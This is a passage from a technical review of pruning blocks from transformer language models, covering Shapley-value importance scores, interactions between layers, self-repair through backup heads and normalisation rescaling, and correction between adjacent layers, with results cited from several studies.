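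In later experiments too, the earliest layers mattered a great deal and many others were individually dispensable. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026), removing a single layer from LLaMA-2-7B raised perplexity by less than 0.5 for 21 of the 31 layers tested. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tests a Falcon model that combines attention with state-space components, another way of carrying information between tokens. Disabling the state-space components in the first third of the layers cut the MMLU score from 56.8% to 25.5%, about chance, while disabling those in the last third cut it only to 53.8%. The early layers were not the only critical ones, however, since disabling attention in the middle third reduced the score on GSM8K maths problems to zero.

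The importance of some early and middle layers also depends on which layers have already been removed. According to *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026), greedy pruning first removes later layers with little damage, but the model collapses abruptly once pruning reaches the early-to-middle layers. The paper attributes this collapse to too little depth remaining for the model to settle on an answer.

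*TACTICL* (Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger, 2026) studied TabPFNv2, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Because the model has only 12 layers, the researchers could run all 4,096 combinations of kept and deleted layers on 47 datasets and calculate exact Shapley values. The first layer was by far the most important when layers were deleted. When each missing layer was instead replaced with a small trained network, the first three layers seemed safe to replace, and the last layer was the most important to keep. A layer can therefore be essential to the model and still do something simple enough for a much smaller network to imitate.

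### Estimating the average with a surrogate

In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) sampled much more widely, with whole blocks as the players. They first ranked blocks by the change in perplexity on passages from books, then deleted a block and ranked the others again. Early and late blocks mostly kept their places, but middle blocks moved considerably. The shifts grew when they kept deleting the lowest-ranked block. Rank changes can exaggerate the underlying effect, because many middle blocks have nearly equal scores, so a tiny change can reorder them.

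They also give an example in which the two least important blocks are not the best pair to delete.

| Deleted blocks | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 27 | 14.9845 |
| 10 | 14.9915 |
| 11 | 15.0154 |
| 27 and 10 | 15.4535 |
| 10 and 11 | 15.4279 |

One-shot pruning chooses blocks 27 and 10. Scoring the blocks again after deleting 27 leads to the same choice, but removing 10 and 11 does slightly less harm. The difference is 0.0256, or 0.17%, and the calibration set was ten texts of at most 128 tokens each. Another ten texts could easily reverse the order. The example shows how a ranking can miss the best pair, but it isn't evidence that missing it matters in practice.

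To estimate each block's average contribution, Ding and colleagues represent a pruned model by a mask, a list of ones and zeros marking which blocks remain. For 32-block models they draw 8,000 random masks, divided equally among those that keep 30, 27, 24, 21 and 18 blocks. Each mask $m$ gets the score

$$s(m) = \frac{\text{perplexity of the intact model}}{\text{perplexity of the pruned model}}.$$

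They train a small neural network, the surrogate, to predict this score from the mask. It has 32 inputs, 64 hidden units and one output. They then generate 80,000 more masks, use the surrogate to predict each score with and without a given block, and average the differences. Finally, they delete the blocks with the lowest averages all at once.

The surrogate makes this practical. Running the sampled models took about 15 minutes on one GPU, and training the surrogate and computing the averages took about another 15. Ding and colleagues estimate that the computation would take at least 160 hours without the surrogate.

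On new masks with the same numbers of blocks as in training, the surrogate explained 94% to 95% of the variation in scores. When three of the five block counts were changed to 16, 14 and 12, this fell to 25%. The surrogate's predictions are therefore useful near the amounts of pruning in its training data, but not for all possible sub-networks.

### How well the averaged scores prune

The table compares these averaged scores with SLEB, which re-scores the blocks after each deletion. It gives perplexity on WikiText-2, with the lower figure in each pair in bold.

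| Model | Method | 3 deleted | 6 deleted | 9 deleted | 12 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | SLEB | **14.2** | 19.5 | 27.5 | 58.1 |
| | Averaged scores | 14.7 | **18.9** | **24.6** | **38.1** |
| Vicuna-7B | SLEB | **19.8** | 26.6 | 38.1 | **65.9** |
| | Averaged scores | 20.7 | **24.6** | **37.5** | 67.9 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | SLEB | 20.4 | 33.6 | 63.8 | **126.9** |
| | Averaged scores | **18.6** | **25.4** | **45.3** | 304.5 |

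Ding and colleagues also measured perplexity on C4 and on PTB, a collection of news text. Across the 36 comparisons, their method did better in 28 and SLEB in seven, with one tie. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much, because the published perplexities for the two methods appear to come from losses rounded to the nearest 1/64 or 1/32, so neighbouring values differ by 1.6% or 3.2%.

The averaged scores did worst when twelve blocks were deleted from LLaMA-3-8B, giving a perplexity of 304.5. Eleven of those blocks form two runs, 8 to 12 and 21 to 26, while SLEB's choices are more scattered. Nearby blocks tend to have positive interactions, and a list of separate averages doesn't show the harm of deleting a whole run. That may explain the result, but the same pruned model beat SLEB's on C4 (65.9 against 90.0) and PTB (173.5 against 190.6). It also averaged 39.1% on eight question-answering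 tests, against 37.0% for SLEB's.

The comparison is not quite a clean test of averaging against re-scoring, because SLEB evaluates 318 trial models to delete twelve blocks, while the surrogate needs 8,000. SLEB was also calibrated on the same ten short texts, far less data than in its original experiments.

Results for deep pruning also varied with the settings. With twelve blocks deleted from LLaMA-2-7B, using 50 or 100 calibration texts instead of ten raised WikiText-2 perplexity from 38.1 to 52.1 and 61.9 respectively, the last of which is worse than SLEB's. Ding and colleagues suggest that the surrogate overfits when the calibration texts are more varied. Changing the number of sampled masks gave perplexities between 38.1 and 54.6. With nine blocks deleted, all these variants stayed between 24.6 and 25.8, so the advantage over SLEB's 27.5 is more dependable at that depth.

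### Which sub-networks enter the average

A layer's average contribution depends on which sub-networks are included in the average. Ding and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2-7B by changing only how they drew the masks. The table again gives perplexity on WikiText-2.

| Blocks kept in the sampled masks | First three blocks chosen for deletion | 9 deleted | 12 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 27, 24, 21, 18 | 21, 23, 11 | 24.6 | 38.1 |
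| 30, 27, 24, 21, 10 | 11, 24, 12 | 25.7 | 48.7 |
| 30, 27, 14, 12, 10 | 11, 12, 23 | 30.8 | 55.6 |
| 30, 16, 14, 12, 10 | 6, 14, 20 | 32.2 | 74.4 |
| No fixed sizes | 19, 8, 16 | 60.0 | 115.6 |

The masks that keep 10 to 16 blocks correspond to models pruned much more heavily than the final one. As their share grew, the averages became less useful for choosing which blocks to delete. None of the first three blocks chosen in the top row are among the first three in either of the bottom two rows. The surrogate may also have been less accurate for some of these samples.

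The true Shapley value includes even more broken models. It gives equal weight to every number of earlier deletions, from none to all the other blocks. In a 32-block model, half of the weight therefore falls on settings where at least 16 blocks have already been deleted. A random set of 16 deletions includes at least one of the first two blocks about three-quarters of the time. In *IMPQ*, Zhao, Derakhshan and colleagues (2025) deleted blocks from Llama 3.1-8B in random orders, and perplexity became enormous after about five deletions. They concluded that Shapley estimates based on deletion are too unstable to be useful.

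The measure of harm determines how much these broken models count. Suppose the intact model has a perplexity of 10. Under the ratio score of Ding and colleagues, a deletion that raises perplexity from 10 to 20 lowers the score by 0.5, while one that raises it from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers the score by 0.005. Both deletions raise next-token loss by 0.69. The ratio therefore gives less weight than the loss to deletions from a model that has already failed, so the two measures can give the same blocks different Shapley rankings.

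Zhao and colleagues studied quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Instead of deleting layers, they lowered the precision of one layer at a time from 4 bits to 2. Perplexity then rose gradually, which makes the average easier to estimate. But a layer that tolerates low precision may still be impossible to delete, so this average doesn't measure the effect of removing it.

Averaging can change a ranking substantially. *SaturQ* (Hill, 2026) compared isolated scores with estimated Shapley values for 24 units in each of two Qwen3 models, again under quantization. The rank correlations were 0.15 and 0.63, and the sum of the isolated scores was 5.9 and 3.5 times the sum of the Shapley values. The Shapley estimates had typical standard errors of 28% and 75%, so some of the disagreement is noise.

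A layer's measured contribution depends on the dataset as well as on which other layers are present. Koshil and colleagues calculated Shapley values with no sampling error over layer subsets, yet the values differed so much between datasets that no single deletion order suited every dataset.

### One number per block

Even exact Shapley values may not identify the best set of blocks to delete, because they give only one number per block. The table shows the harm from the set each method chooses when it must delete two of four blocks. Two of the four are a pair from the earlier examples, and the other two are unrelated blocks that each cause a harm of 0.3 when deleted.

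| Pair in the model | One-shot | Re-scoring | Shapley ranking | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Writer and reader | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Unlike re-scoring, the Shapley ranking works for the writer and reader. Each has a value of 0.25, below the 0.3 of each unrelated block, so we delete both. But if we deleted only one block, the same ranking would lead us to remove the writer or the reader, for a harm of 0.5, when removing an unrelated block would cause a harm of 0.3.

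With duplicates, the best choice is to keep one duplicate and one unrelated block. Each duplicate has a Shapley value of 0.5, so the ranking keeps both and deletes the two unrelated blocks. More samples would not help, because Shapley values satisfy a symmetry rule that gives interchangeable components equal values. The ranking can therefore keep one duplicate and delete the other only by breaking a tie.

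Searching over whole sets of layers avoids this problem because it directly measures the harm from removing them together. Koshil and colleagues compared greedy deletion with the true best set of each size. On classification tasks, greedy deletion's results stayed close to those of the best set for up to six of the 12 layers. Beyond six, its results fell sharply and varied widely between datasets.

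### Pairwise interaction indices

A pairwise Shapley interaction index keeps some of the information that separate values lose. For blocks $i$ and $j$, it is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\Big[D(S\cup\{i,j\}) - D(S\cup\{i\}) - D(S\cup\{j\}) + D(S)\Big].$$

The bracket is the interaction between the two blocks after the blocks in $S$ are removed, and the index averages it over all such sets. In the four-block examples, the index is 0.8 for the duplicates and −0.5 for the writer and reader. A pruner could use the positive value as a warning against deleting both duplicates, and the negative value as a reason to consider deleting the writer and reader together.

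The index can also reveal relationships that pairwise tests in the intact model miss. If any one of three blocks is enough, every pair has an interaction of zero while the third block is present. When the third is removed, the remaining two are duplicates with an interaction of 1.0. The index averages the two cases and gives each pair 0.5.

Estimating an index for every pair of blocks takes much more computation than estimating single-block values. A 32-block model has 496 pairs, and each sampled setting requires four pruned models. With 100 settings per pair and no sharing of results, that comes to 198,400 trials. At the speed Ding and colleagues reached with ten short texts, this would take about six hours, and larger calibration sets would take proportionally longer. Each estimate is also noisier because it combines four measurements instead of two. Because the index is an average, it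 can be near zero for a pair that interacts positively in some settings and negatively in others.

There is little evidence that pairwise averages improve compression, and the closest tests concern quantization. Zhao and colleagues used a substitute for the index that needs less computation, based on how the layers' measured contributions vary together across random orders. In Llama 3.2-3B, average perplexity was 2,810 without the pairwise terms, 2,830 with all of them, and 2,790 with the terms shrunk by half to reduce noise. The best setting improved perplexity by less than 1%, and all three models were badly damaged. Estimating the values for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 18 hours on one GPU.

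Hill got better results without measuring pairs. His formula gives each unit one number and assumes that each further change removes a fixed fraction of the performance left to lose. In two Qwen3 models, it predicted the damage from new configurations with median errors of 6.9% and 11.4%. In both models, configurations chosen with the formula did significantly less damage than those chosen with Zhao and colleagues' method at each of the four tightest memory budgets. The formula needed three measured configurations, while the pairwise method used 2,410 for one model and 942 for the other.

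One number per unit can therefore be enough when damage mainly levels off as more units are removed. However, the formula cannot represent cases where removing units together does more damage than the sum of removing each alone, as happens with duplicated blocks.

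## What changes inside the model when a layer is removed

The experiments described so far delete parts of a model and measure how its predictions change. Other researchers record what each remaining part adds to the residual stream before and after a removal. Most of them remove single sublayers or attention heads rather than whole blocks, but their measurements show how one removal can change the effect of another.

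### Direct and total effects

A component's output can affect the prediction in two ways. It stays in the residual stream, so it reaches the model's final step directly. Later components also read it, which changes what they write.

The direct effect covers only the first route. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, calculate it from the model's final step, which divides the stream vector by its overall size $\sigma$ and compares the result with a fixed direction $w$ for each possible next token. Because the final stream is a sum, each token's logit is also a sum:

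$$\text{logit} = \sum_c \frac{w \cdot c}{\sigma}.$$

Here $c$ runs over the outputs of all the sublayers, plus the original token vector. Each term is one component's direct effect on that token.

The total effect is the change in the logit when an experimenter ablates the component and every later component recomputes its output. The deletion scores in earlier sections are total effects, measured on loss or accuracy instead of a logit.

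Ablating a head would lower the correct next token's logit by about the head's direct effect if no later component used the head's output. Self-repair makes the drop smaller. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on that logit. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, changes elsewhere in the model have made up the other 0.3.

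Self-repair has a simple connection to the interactions in earlier sections. Suppose block $B$ is the only part of the model that responds to block $A$, and $\sigma$ stays fixed. Let $a$ be the direct effect of $A$, $b$ the direct effect of $B$ in the intact model, and $b'$ the direct effect of $B$ once $A$ has gone. If harm means the fall in the correct token's logit, then

$$D(A) = a + b - b', \qquad D(B) = b, \qquad D(A,B) = a + b,$$

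and therefore

$$I(A,B) = b' - b.$$

The interaction equals the change in what $B$ writes to the output. It also equals the gap between $A$'s direct effect and its deletion score, because $D(A) = a - I(A,B)$. The three invented pairs from the mathematical section have the following values in these formulas.

| Pair | $a$ | $b$ | $b'$ | $D(A)$ | $D(B)$ | $I(A,B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
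| Writer $A$ and reader $B$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmful block $A$ and corrector $B$ | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The formulas are only a guide, because in a real model many later components respond at once and also respond to one another. But they predict that a positive interaction should appear as a later component that contributes more to the correct answer, or opposes it less, after the earlier one is removed.

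### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for such changes in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 blocks, built and trained like DeepMind's Chinchilla. As prompts, they used 1,209 factual statements from the Counterfact dataset, each cut off before its last part, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the intact model's most likely next token. They then ablated one attention or MLP sublayer at a time, replacing its output at the last token with its outputs on 15 other prompts.

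For most prompts and sublayers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later components. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers.

Removing a layer can change what later sublayers do. In one example, ablating the attention sublayer of block 18 substantially increased the direct effect of the attention sublayer in block 20, while the other attention sublayers hardly changed. Many late MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit also lowered it less. Both changes pushed the logit back up. McGrath and colleagues called the compensation by the later attention sublayer the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

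Compensation was measured by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later sublayers and comparing the sum with the direct effect of the ablated sublayer. It was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a sublayer with a direct effect of 1.0 would have a total effect of about 0.3. Compensation was incomplete on average for every attention sublayer past block 13. The summed changes tracked the ablated sublayer's direct effect most closely at block 23, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. Attention sublayers contributed a larger share of the compensation after early ablations than after later ones, and by block 23 MLPs contributed almost all of it.

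The remaining layers recovered a different percentage of the removed layer's direct effect depending on its depth, so ablation scores understate some layers more than others. If the percentage were constant, the scores would still rank the layers by their direct effects. The understatement isn't a problem when pruning a single layer, because the remaining layers still compensate for it in the pruned model, but a second deletion may remove the layer that was compensating for the first.

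Kevin Wang and colleagues, who had earlier found similar behaviour in GPT-2 small, suggested that dropout might cause self-repair. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which tends to make the network less dependent on any one part. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout or random layer skipping, so it requires neither. They speculate that training itself sometimes breaks a component temporarily, which would favour the same robustness, but they did not test this.

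### Backup heads

The best-documented case of a later component contributing more after an earlier one is removed is in GPT-2 small. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Three attention heads, which Kevin Wang and colleagues called name movers, attend from the end of the sentence back to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Eight others, the backup name movers, contribute little in the intact model but more when the name movers are removed.

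In their work on conditional co-ablation, Gong and colleagues measured how far the correct name's logit exceeds the other name's. Removing the three name movers reduced the average margin by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct effects of the heads on the margin changed much more.

| Heads | Intact model | Without the name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
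| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

The backup heads' contribution tripled, but this increase accounted for slightly less than half of the recovery. The rest came from the other heads, whose combined contribution to the correct name was negative in the intact model and slightly positive afterwards. These figures are calculated with each run's own final normalisation, so they also include any rescaling of the remaining contributions.

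Ablating the name movers and the backups together shows how much the model had come to depend on the backups.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together has almost twice the effect of removing each one separately and adding up the results, while for random sets of the same size the effects were roughly additive. Removing the eight backups lowers the margin by 0.30 when the name movers are in place and by 1.02 (1.30 − 0.28) when they are gone, so the interaction between the two groups is 0.72. With all eleven removed, the model still keeps about half its original margin.

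Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups' growth protects the margin. They removed the name movers while holding the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

Rushing and Nanda give reasons to doubt that backup heads exist only to take over when other heads are removed. On a wider range of text, the backup heads sometimes copy names in the intact model too. They also began copying names when Rushing and Nanda fed them the residual stream that the earlier name movers normally read. Both groups may therefore respond to the same signal in the stream, which the name movers usually cancel once they have copied the name.

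This would fit what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the stream carries an estimate of the answer and each layer reduces the remaining error. Removing an early layer would then leave more error for later layers to correct, and no layer would need to serve only as a backup. In support, they found heads that suppress themselves. For example, adding the output of one head in GPT-2 medium back into its own input reduced its direct effect. They regard the evidence as preliminary and note that some kinds of heads, such as induction heads, do not seem to have backups. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came next.

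A later experiment suggests that even induction heads have some redundancy. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how much better GPT-2 small predicts a random sequence of tokens the second time it appears. Ablating the five known induction heads removed 60.8% of this advantage, while ablating a group of 30 heads that includes those five removed 94.7%. Random groups of 30 heads with the same distribution across layers removed a median of 1.9%. Wang describes the other 25 heads as nearly inert when ablated individually, which points to backup behaviour or many small interacting effects, rather than each head making its own small contribution to copying.

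### Why intact-model scores can miss a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to detect from the intact model by examining each component separately. Their example has a set of primary components, a backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$. Both $b$ and $n$ have an activation of 1, and ablation sets the activation to 0. The model's logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w,$$

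where $a_b$ is the activation of $b$, and $q$ is 1 if the primary components are present and 0 if they are not. The vector $w$ is the change in the logits that the primary components normally produce. The irrelevant component does not appear in the formula.

In the intact model, $q = 1$, so the bracket equals 1 for any value of $a_b$. Ablating $b$ or $n$ separately changes nothing. Small changes to their activations also have no effect, so both slopes are zero. Any score based on a component's activation, slope and separate ablation effect must therefore give $b$ and $n$ the same value.

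Removing the primary components sets $q = 0$, and the bracket then equals $a_b$. The logits don't change, because $b$ now supplies all of $w$. Ablating $b$ as well removes $w$ completely, while ablating $n$ still changes nothing.

The formula is not specific to attention heads, so the same ambiguity is possible for blocks. If deleting a block on its own does no harm, the block may be useless, or it may be the model's only protection against losing another block. The proof does not show that trained models contain perfectly dormant backups, and the eight backups in GPT-2 small are not, since their separate effects add up to 0.37.

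Conditional co-ablation looks for backups by ablating each candidate $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removal of a chosen set $S$. The score is the growth in its effect:

$$\text{growth}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S) - \mathcal{E}(u).$$

$\mathcal{E}$ measures how much the logits change, giving more weight to tokens with high probability under the intact model. The method requires two ablations per candidate, far fewer than testing every combination would require.

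Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small. They report the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which would be 0.5 for a random ranking.

| Score | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.67 |
| Ablation effect after removal of the name movers | 0.76 |
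| Growth between the two | 0.94 |

The result depends on which heads are removed first. Gong and colleagues repeated the test with 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal causes. The probability fell to about 0.40.

The best score for finding backups may not be the best for pruning. Iterative pruning uses each block's ablation effect after the previous removal, because the choice of what to remove next depends on how important a block is now, whether or not it was important before.

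Comparing heads can also reveal backups without ablation. Gong and colleagues measured how closely the size of each head's output rises and falls with that of the name movers in the intact model. This measure ranked the backups almost as well as growth did, with a probability of 0.93. The result does not contradict the proof, which covers only scores that examine each component separately.

The evidence from other models is less specific. Gong and colleagues tested eight models from the Pythia, GPT-Neo, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads and ten more heads chosen by growth, then measured the damage on repeated random text. The damage was 1.9 to 22.5 times as large as when they chose the ten extra heads at random.

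However, no one has documented the backup heads in these models, and a method can do well on the test by finding any heads that matter for copying. A gradient-based score from the intact models did slightly better than growth on average, causing 6.9 times as much damage as random choices, compared with 6.7 times for growth. The results show that growth finds important heads in many models, but not that those heads are dormant backups.

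Gong and colleagues also compared growth with how much repair each head did, across twelve combinations of prompts and removed heads. The rank correlation was positive in eleven of them but averaged only 0.12. Growth therefore identifies the backup heads in the name task well but is only weakly related to repair in general.

### Rescaling by normalisation

Some self-repair happens without any later head or MLP. In Pythia-1B, the attention and MLP sublayers of each block run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last block. Even so, Rushing and Nanda found that ablating some of these heads lowers the correct token's logit by less than their direct effect.

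The final normalisation divides the stream by its size. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, the division leaves everything else larger. Let $\sigma$ be the size before the ablation and $\sigma'$ the size after it, and let $\Delta_{\text{head}}$ be the change in the head's direct effect. Then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta_{\text{head}}.$$

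For example, suppose the correct token's logit is 15, and the ablated head had a direct effect of 0.5. If the stream shrinks so that $\sigma/\sigma' = 1.02$, the rescaling adds 0.30 to the logit and the loss of the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect because it applies to the whole logit, and the head supplied only a small part of that.

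The residual stream usually shrinks when a head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda examined a head in the last block of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Resample ablation shrank the stream on 91% of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on all of them. They suggest that a head with a strong direct effect tends to promote the same next token as other components, so its output points partly in the same direction as the stream and lengthens it.

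Across several models, rescaling made up about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this as a rough figure, partly because they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating the average.

Chen and colleagues found in two Llama models that deleting a block leaves the values in the residual stream too small, so deletion should also cause rescaling. Later sublayers also normalise their inputs, so the remaining contributions become relatively larger there as well as at the output.

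When the final rescaling raises the correct token's logit, it multiplies the logits of wrong tokens by the same factor. This makes the model more confident but leaves its ranking of the tokens unchanged, so it cannot correct a wrong answer. Measuring repair by the correct token's logit can therefore give a higher estimate than measuring it by accuracy.

Rescaling does not explain the growth of the backup heads in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues fixed the scale of every normalisation step at its value in the intact model, the backups retained about 80% of their growth. The probability of ranking a backup above another head rose from 0.94 to 0.98, because the other heads' growth fell.

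### Loss of an opposing output

Unlike backups, the late MLPs in the Hydra experiment compensated by suppressing the intact model's top token less once an earlier attention sublayer stopped promoting it. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In their example, an early component adds $x$ to a token's logit, and a later component subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Ablating the early component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$.

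This case is particularly misleading for one-shot pruning. With $x = 1$, deleting the early component alone causes a harm of 0.3. Deleting the later one alone raises the correct token's logit by 0.7, a harm of −0.7. The scores sum to −0.4, which predicts that deleting both will help. But deleting both causes a harm of 0.3, so the interaction is +0.7.

In many cases, a few neurons do much of this repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head near the end of Llama-7B and examined the final MLP, which has 11,008 neurons, on the 2% of tokens where the head mattered most. On more than 40% of those tokens, the neuron that compensated most restored at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. Such neurons had often been lowering the correct token's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

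The neurons involved in repair change from prompt to prompt. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the final MLP's neurons change slightly after an ablation and that these changes mostly cancel out. A pruner therefore has no fixed set of repair neurons to identify in advance and protect.

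### How partial and noisy the repair is

Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text from The Pile, the collection used to train the Pythia models, and averaged the results for Pythia-1B over a million tokens. Many heads showed self-repair, especially in later layers, but on average it was incomplete.

The averages hide large differences between tokens. Ablating the same head in Pythia-410M could lead to almost no repair on one token and more than complete repair on another, raising the correct token's logit. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the size of the direct effect did not predict the fall in the logit. McGrath and colleagues found a much tighter relationship between the two at block 23 of their model, but they used only short factual prompts and ablated a whole sublayer at a time.

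An importance score averaged over a calibration set combines tokens on which the model compensates well for the missing layer with tokens on which it does not. Two layers may have the same average score even though removing each one harms predictions on different texts. This may partly explain why the pruning experiments gave different results with different calibration sets, although no one has traced those differences to self-repair.

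Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation puts a model into internal states that do not occur in normal use, and that some of the compensation may be a side effect. Rescaling is a clear example, since it follows from the arithmetic of normalisation. The term "self-repair" can therefore be misleading, because it suggests that models have learned to recover from damage.

### Correction between adjacent layers

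Another kind of dependence exists before any block is removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vector each whole block adds to the residual stream with the vector the next block adds. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent blocks tended to add partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 and some pairs reaching −0.4. If blocks mostly built on one another's work, these vectors would point in similar or unrelated directions.

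When two blocks' outputs have equal length, a cosine similarity of −0.2 between them means that the second output cancels a fifth of the first. The pattern is too strong to be chance, because when Patrawala and colleagues compared the outputs of adjacent blocks on different tokens, the similarities averaged almost zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Blocks further apart did not cancel each other's outputs on average. The cancellation was strongest in the first two-thirds of the stack. It developed during training, and in OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training and visible after 21%.

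GPT-2 and the Phi models do not show correction between adjacent layers. Yet GPT-2 small has the best-documented backup heads, so self-repair does not depend on that correction.

Opposite outputs alone do not show that the second block responds to the first, because both could be responding to something earlier. Patrawala and colleagues therefore changed the strength of the first block's output. If $x$ is the stream before that block and $u$ is what the block adds, they gave the next block the input

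$$x + (1 + \alpha)\,u$$

for values of $\alpha$ from −1 to 1. As $\alpha$ rose, the next block's output became more opposed to $u$, in a nearly straight line. As $\alpha$ fell, the opposition weakened. The next block's output therefore depends directly on what the previous one wrote.

Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes $u$ completely, so the next block gets the same input as if the previous block had been deleted. In some layers, most strongly the early ones, the next block's output then pointed partly in the direction of $u$, so it partly replaced the missing vector instead of cancelling it as before.

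Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing self-repair after a whole block is deleted. But cosine similarity measures direction, not size, so it cannot show how much of the missing vector the next block restored. Patrawala and colleagues also define the change for one token, while deleting a block changes every position. They caution that such large changes put the model in unnatural states, and that the replacement may come from a separate mechanism.

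They also examined which parts of the previous block's output the next block cancels. They calculated how far the next block's output moves along a given direction when its input is pushed slightly in that direction, relative to the size of the push. A value of −1 means the block cancels the push completely, 0 means it leaves the push unchanged, and 0.5 means it adds half as much again. They did this for the 50 directions in which the previous block's output was largest. The values clustered around −1 and 0.5 where adjacent blocks opposed each other, and around 0 where they did not.

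The next block therefore cancels some parts of the previous block's output and strengthens others. If the same values held for a full deletion, removing a block would have no lasting effect in directions with values near −1, because the next block would have erased that content anyway. In directions with values near 0.5, the deletion would remove one and a half times what the block wrote. These estimates are rough because the 50 directions cover little more than 15% of the variance in the block's output, and the calculation was accurate to about 5% only for changes of up to a tenth of that output.

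To explain the pattern, Patrawala and colleagues suggest a mechanism they call propose-and-reject, which they did not test. In this mechanism, one block writes several possible interpretations of a token, and the next block uses the context to remove the wrong ones. For the "202" in "1,808,202", the first block might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the second might keep only the one for millions.

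### What this explains about deleted blocks

When a second block cancels part of what a first block wrote, the interaction between them can be positive or negative, depending on whether the cancelled content helped the answer. If the first block writes wrong guesses and the second removes them, deleting the first leaves less for the second to remove, and the interaction is negative, as with the harmful block and its corrector. If the second block opposes something useful, as the late MLPs did in the Hydra experiment, the interaction is positive. The cosine similarity is negative in both cases, so it cannot predict the sign of the interaction.

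Su and colleagues found that interactions between nearby groups of blocks were positive on average, except for the critical groups. So the correction of wrong guesses is probably not the main source of interactions between neighbours, unless other effects outweigh it. Some correction could have gone unmeasured, because each group contained two adjacent blocks and correction within a group does not count as an interaction. Correction between adjacent blocks also cannot explain the suspected link between blocks 23 and 31 of Mistral-7B, which are eight blocks apart.

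Self-repair fits the positive interactions better. Backup components, weaker opposition and the replacement of missing content would all make a single deletion look less harmful than it would if later blocks did not compensate. In the Hydra example, the main response in attention came two blocks after the ablation, and Su and colleagues found that interactions shrink with distance. But none of these studies measured both the repair and the joint harm for the same pairs of deleted blocks. A direct test would be to delete one block, record which later blocks' direct effects change most, and check whether also deleting those blocks does more harm than their original scores predict.

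This account does not extend to the earliest blocks. McGrath and colleagues found that early sublayers have large total effects but almost no direct effect, because nearly all of their influence passes through later layers. That leaves little direct effect for later layers to replace, so self-repair of this kind does little to explain why deleting an early block can ruin a model. It also does not explain the large negative interactions between critical blocks.

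## Evidence that many deletions nearly add, and dependence created by the measurement

Blocks can depend strongly on each other, but deleting one middle block often does little harm, and random deletions often make a model worse gradually rather than suddenly. Some apparent interactions come from the measurement. The choice of scale, test or calibration text can make independent effects appear to interact, or hide a real interaction.

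### Image networks that behave like ensembles

The best-known evidence for weak dependence comes from residual networks, image classifiers whose blocks add their outputs to a running stream, as a transformer's blocks do. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tested a 54-block residual network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Deleting any one block made no noticeable difference, except that deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution had a modest effect. Deleting any one layer of VGG, an older design without a residual stream, reduced its accuracy to chance.

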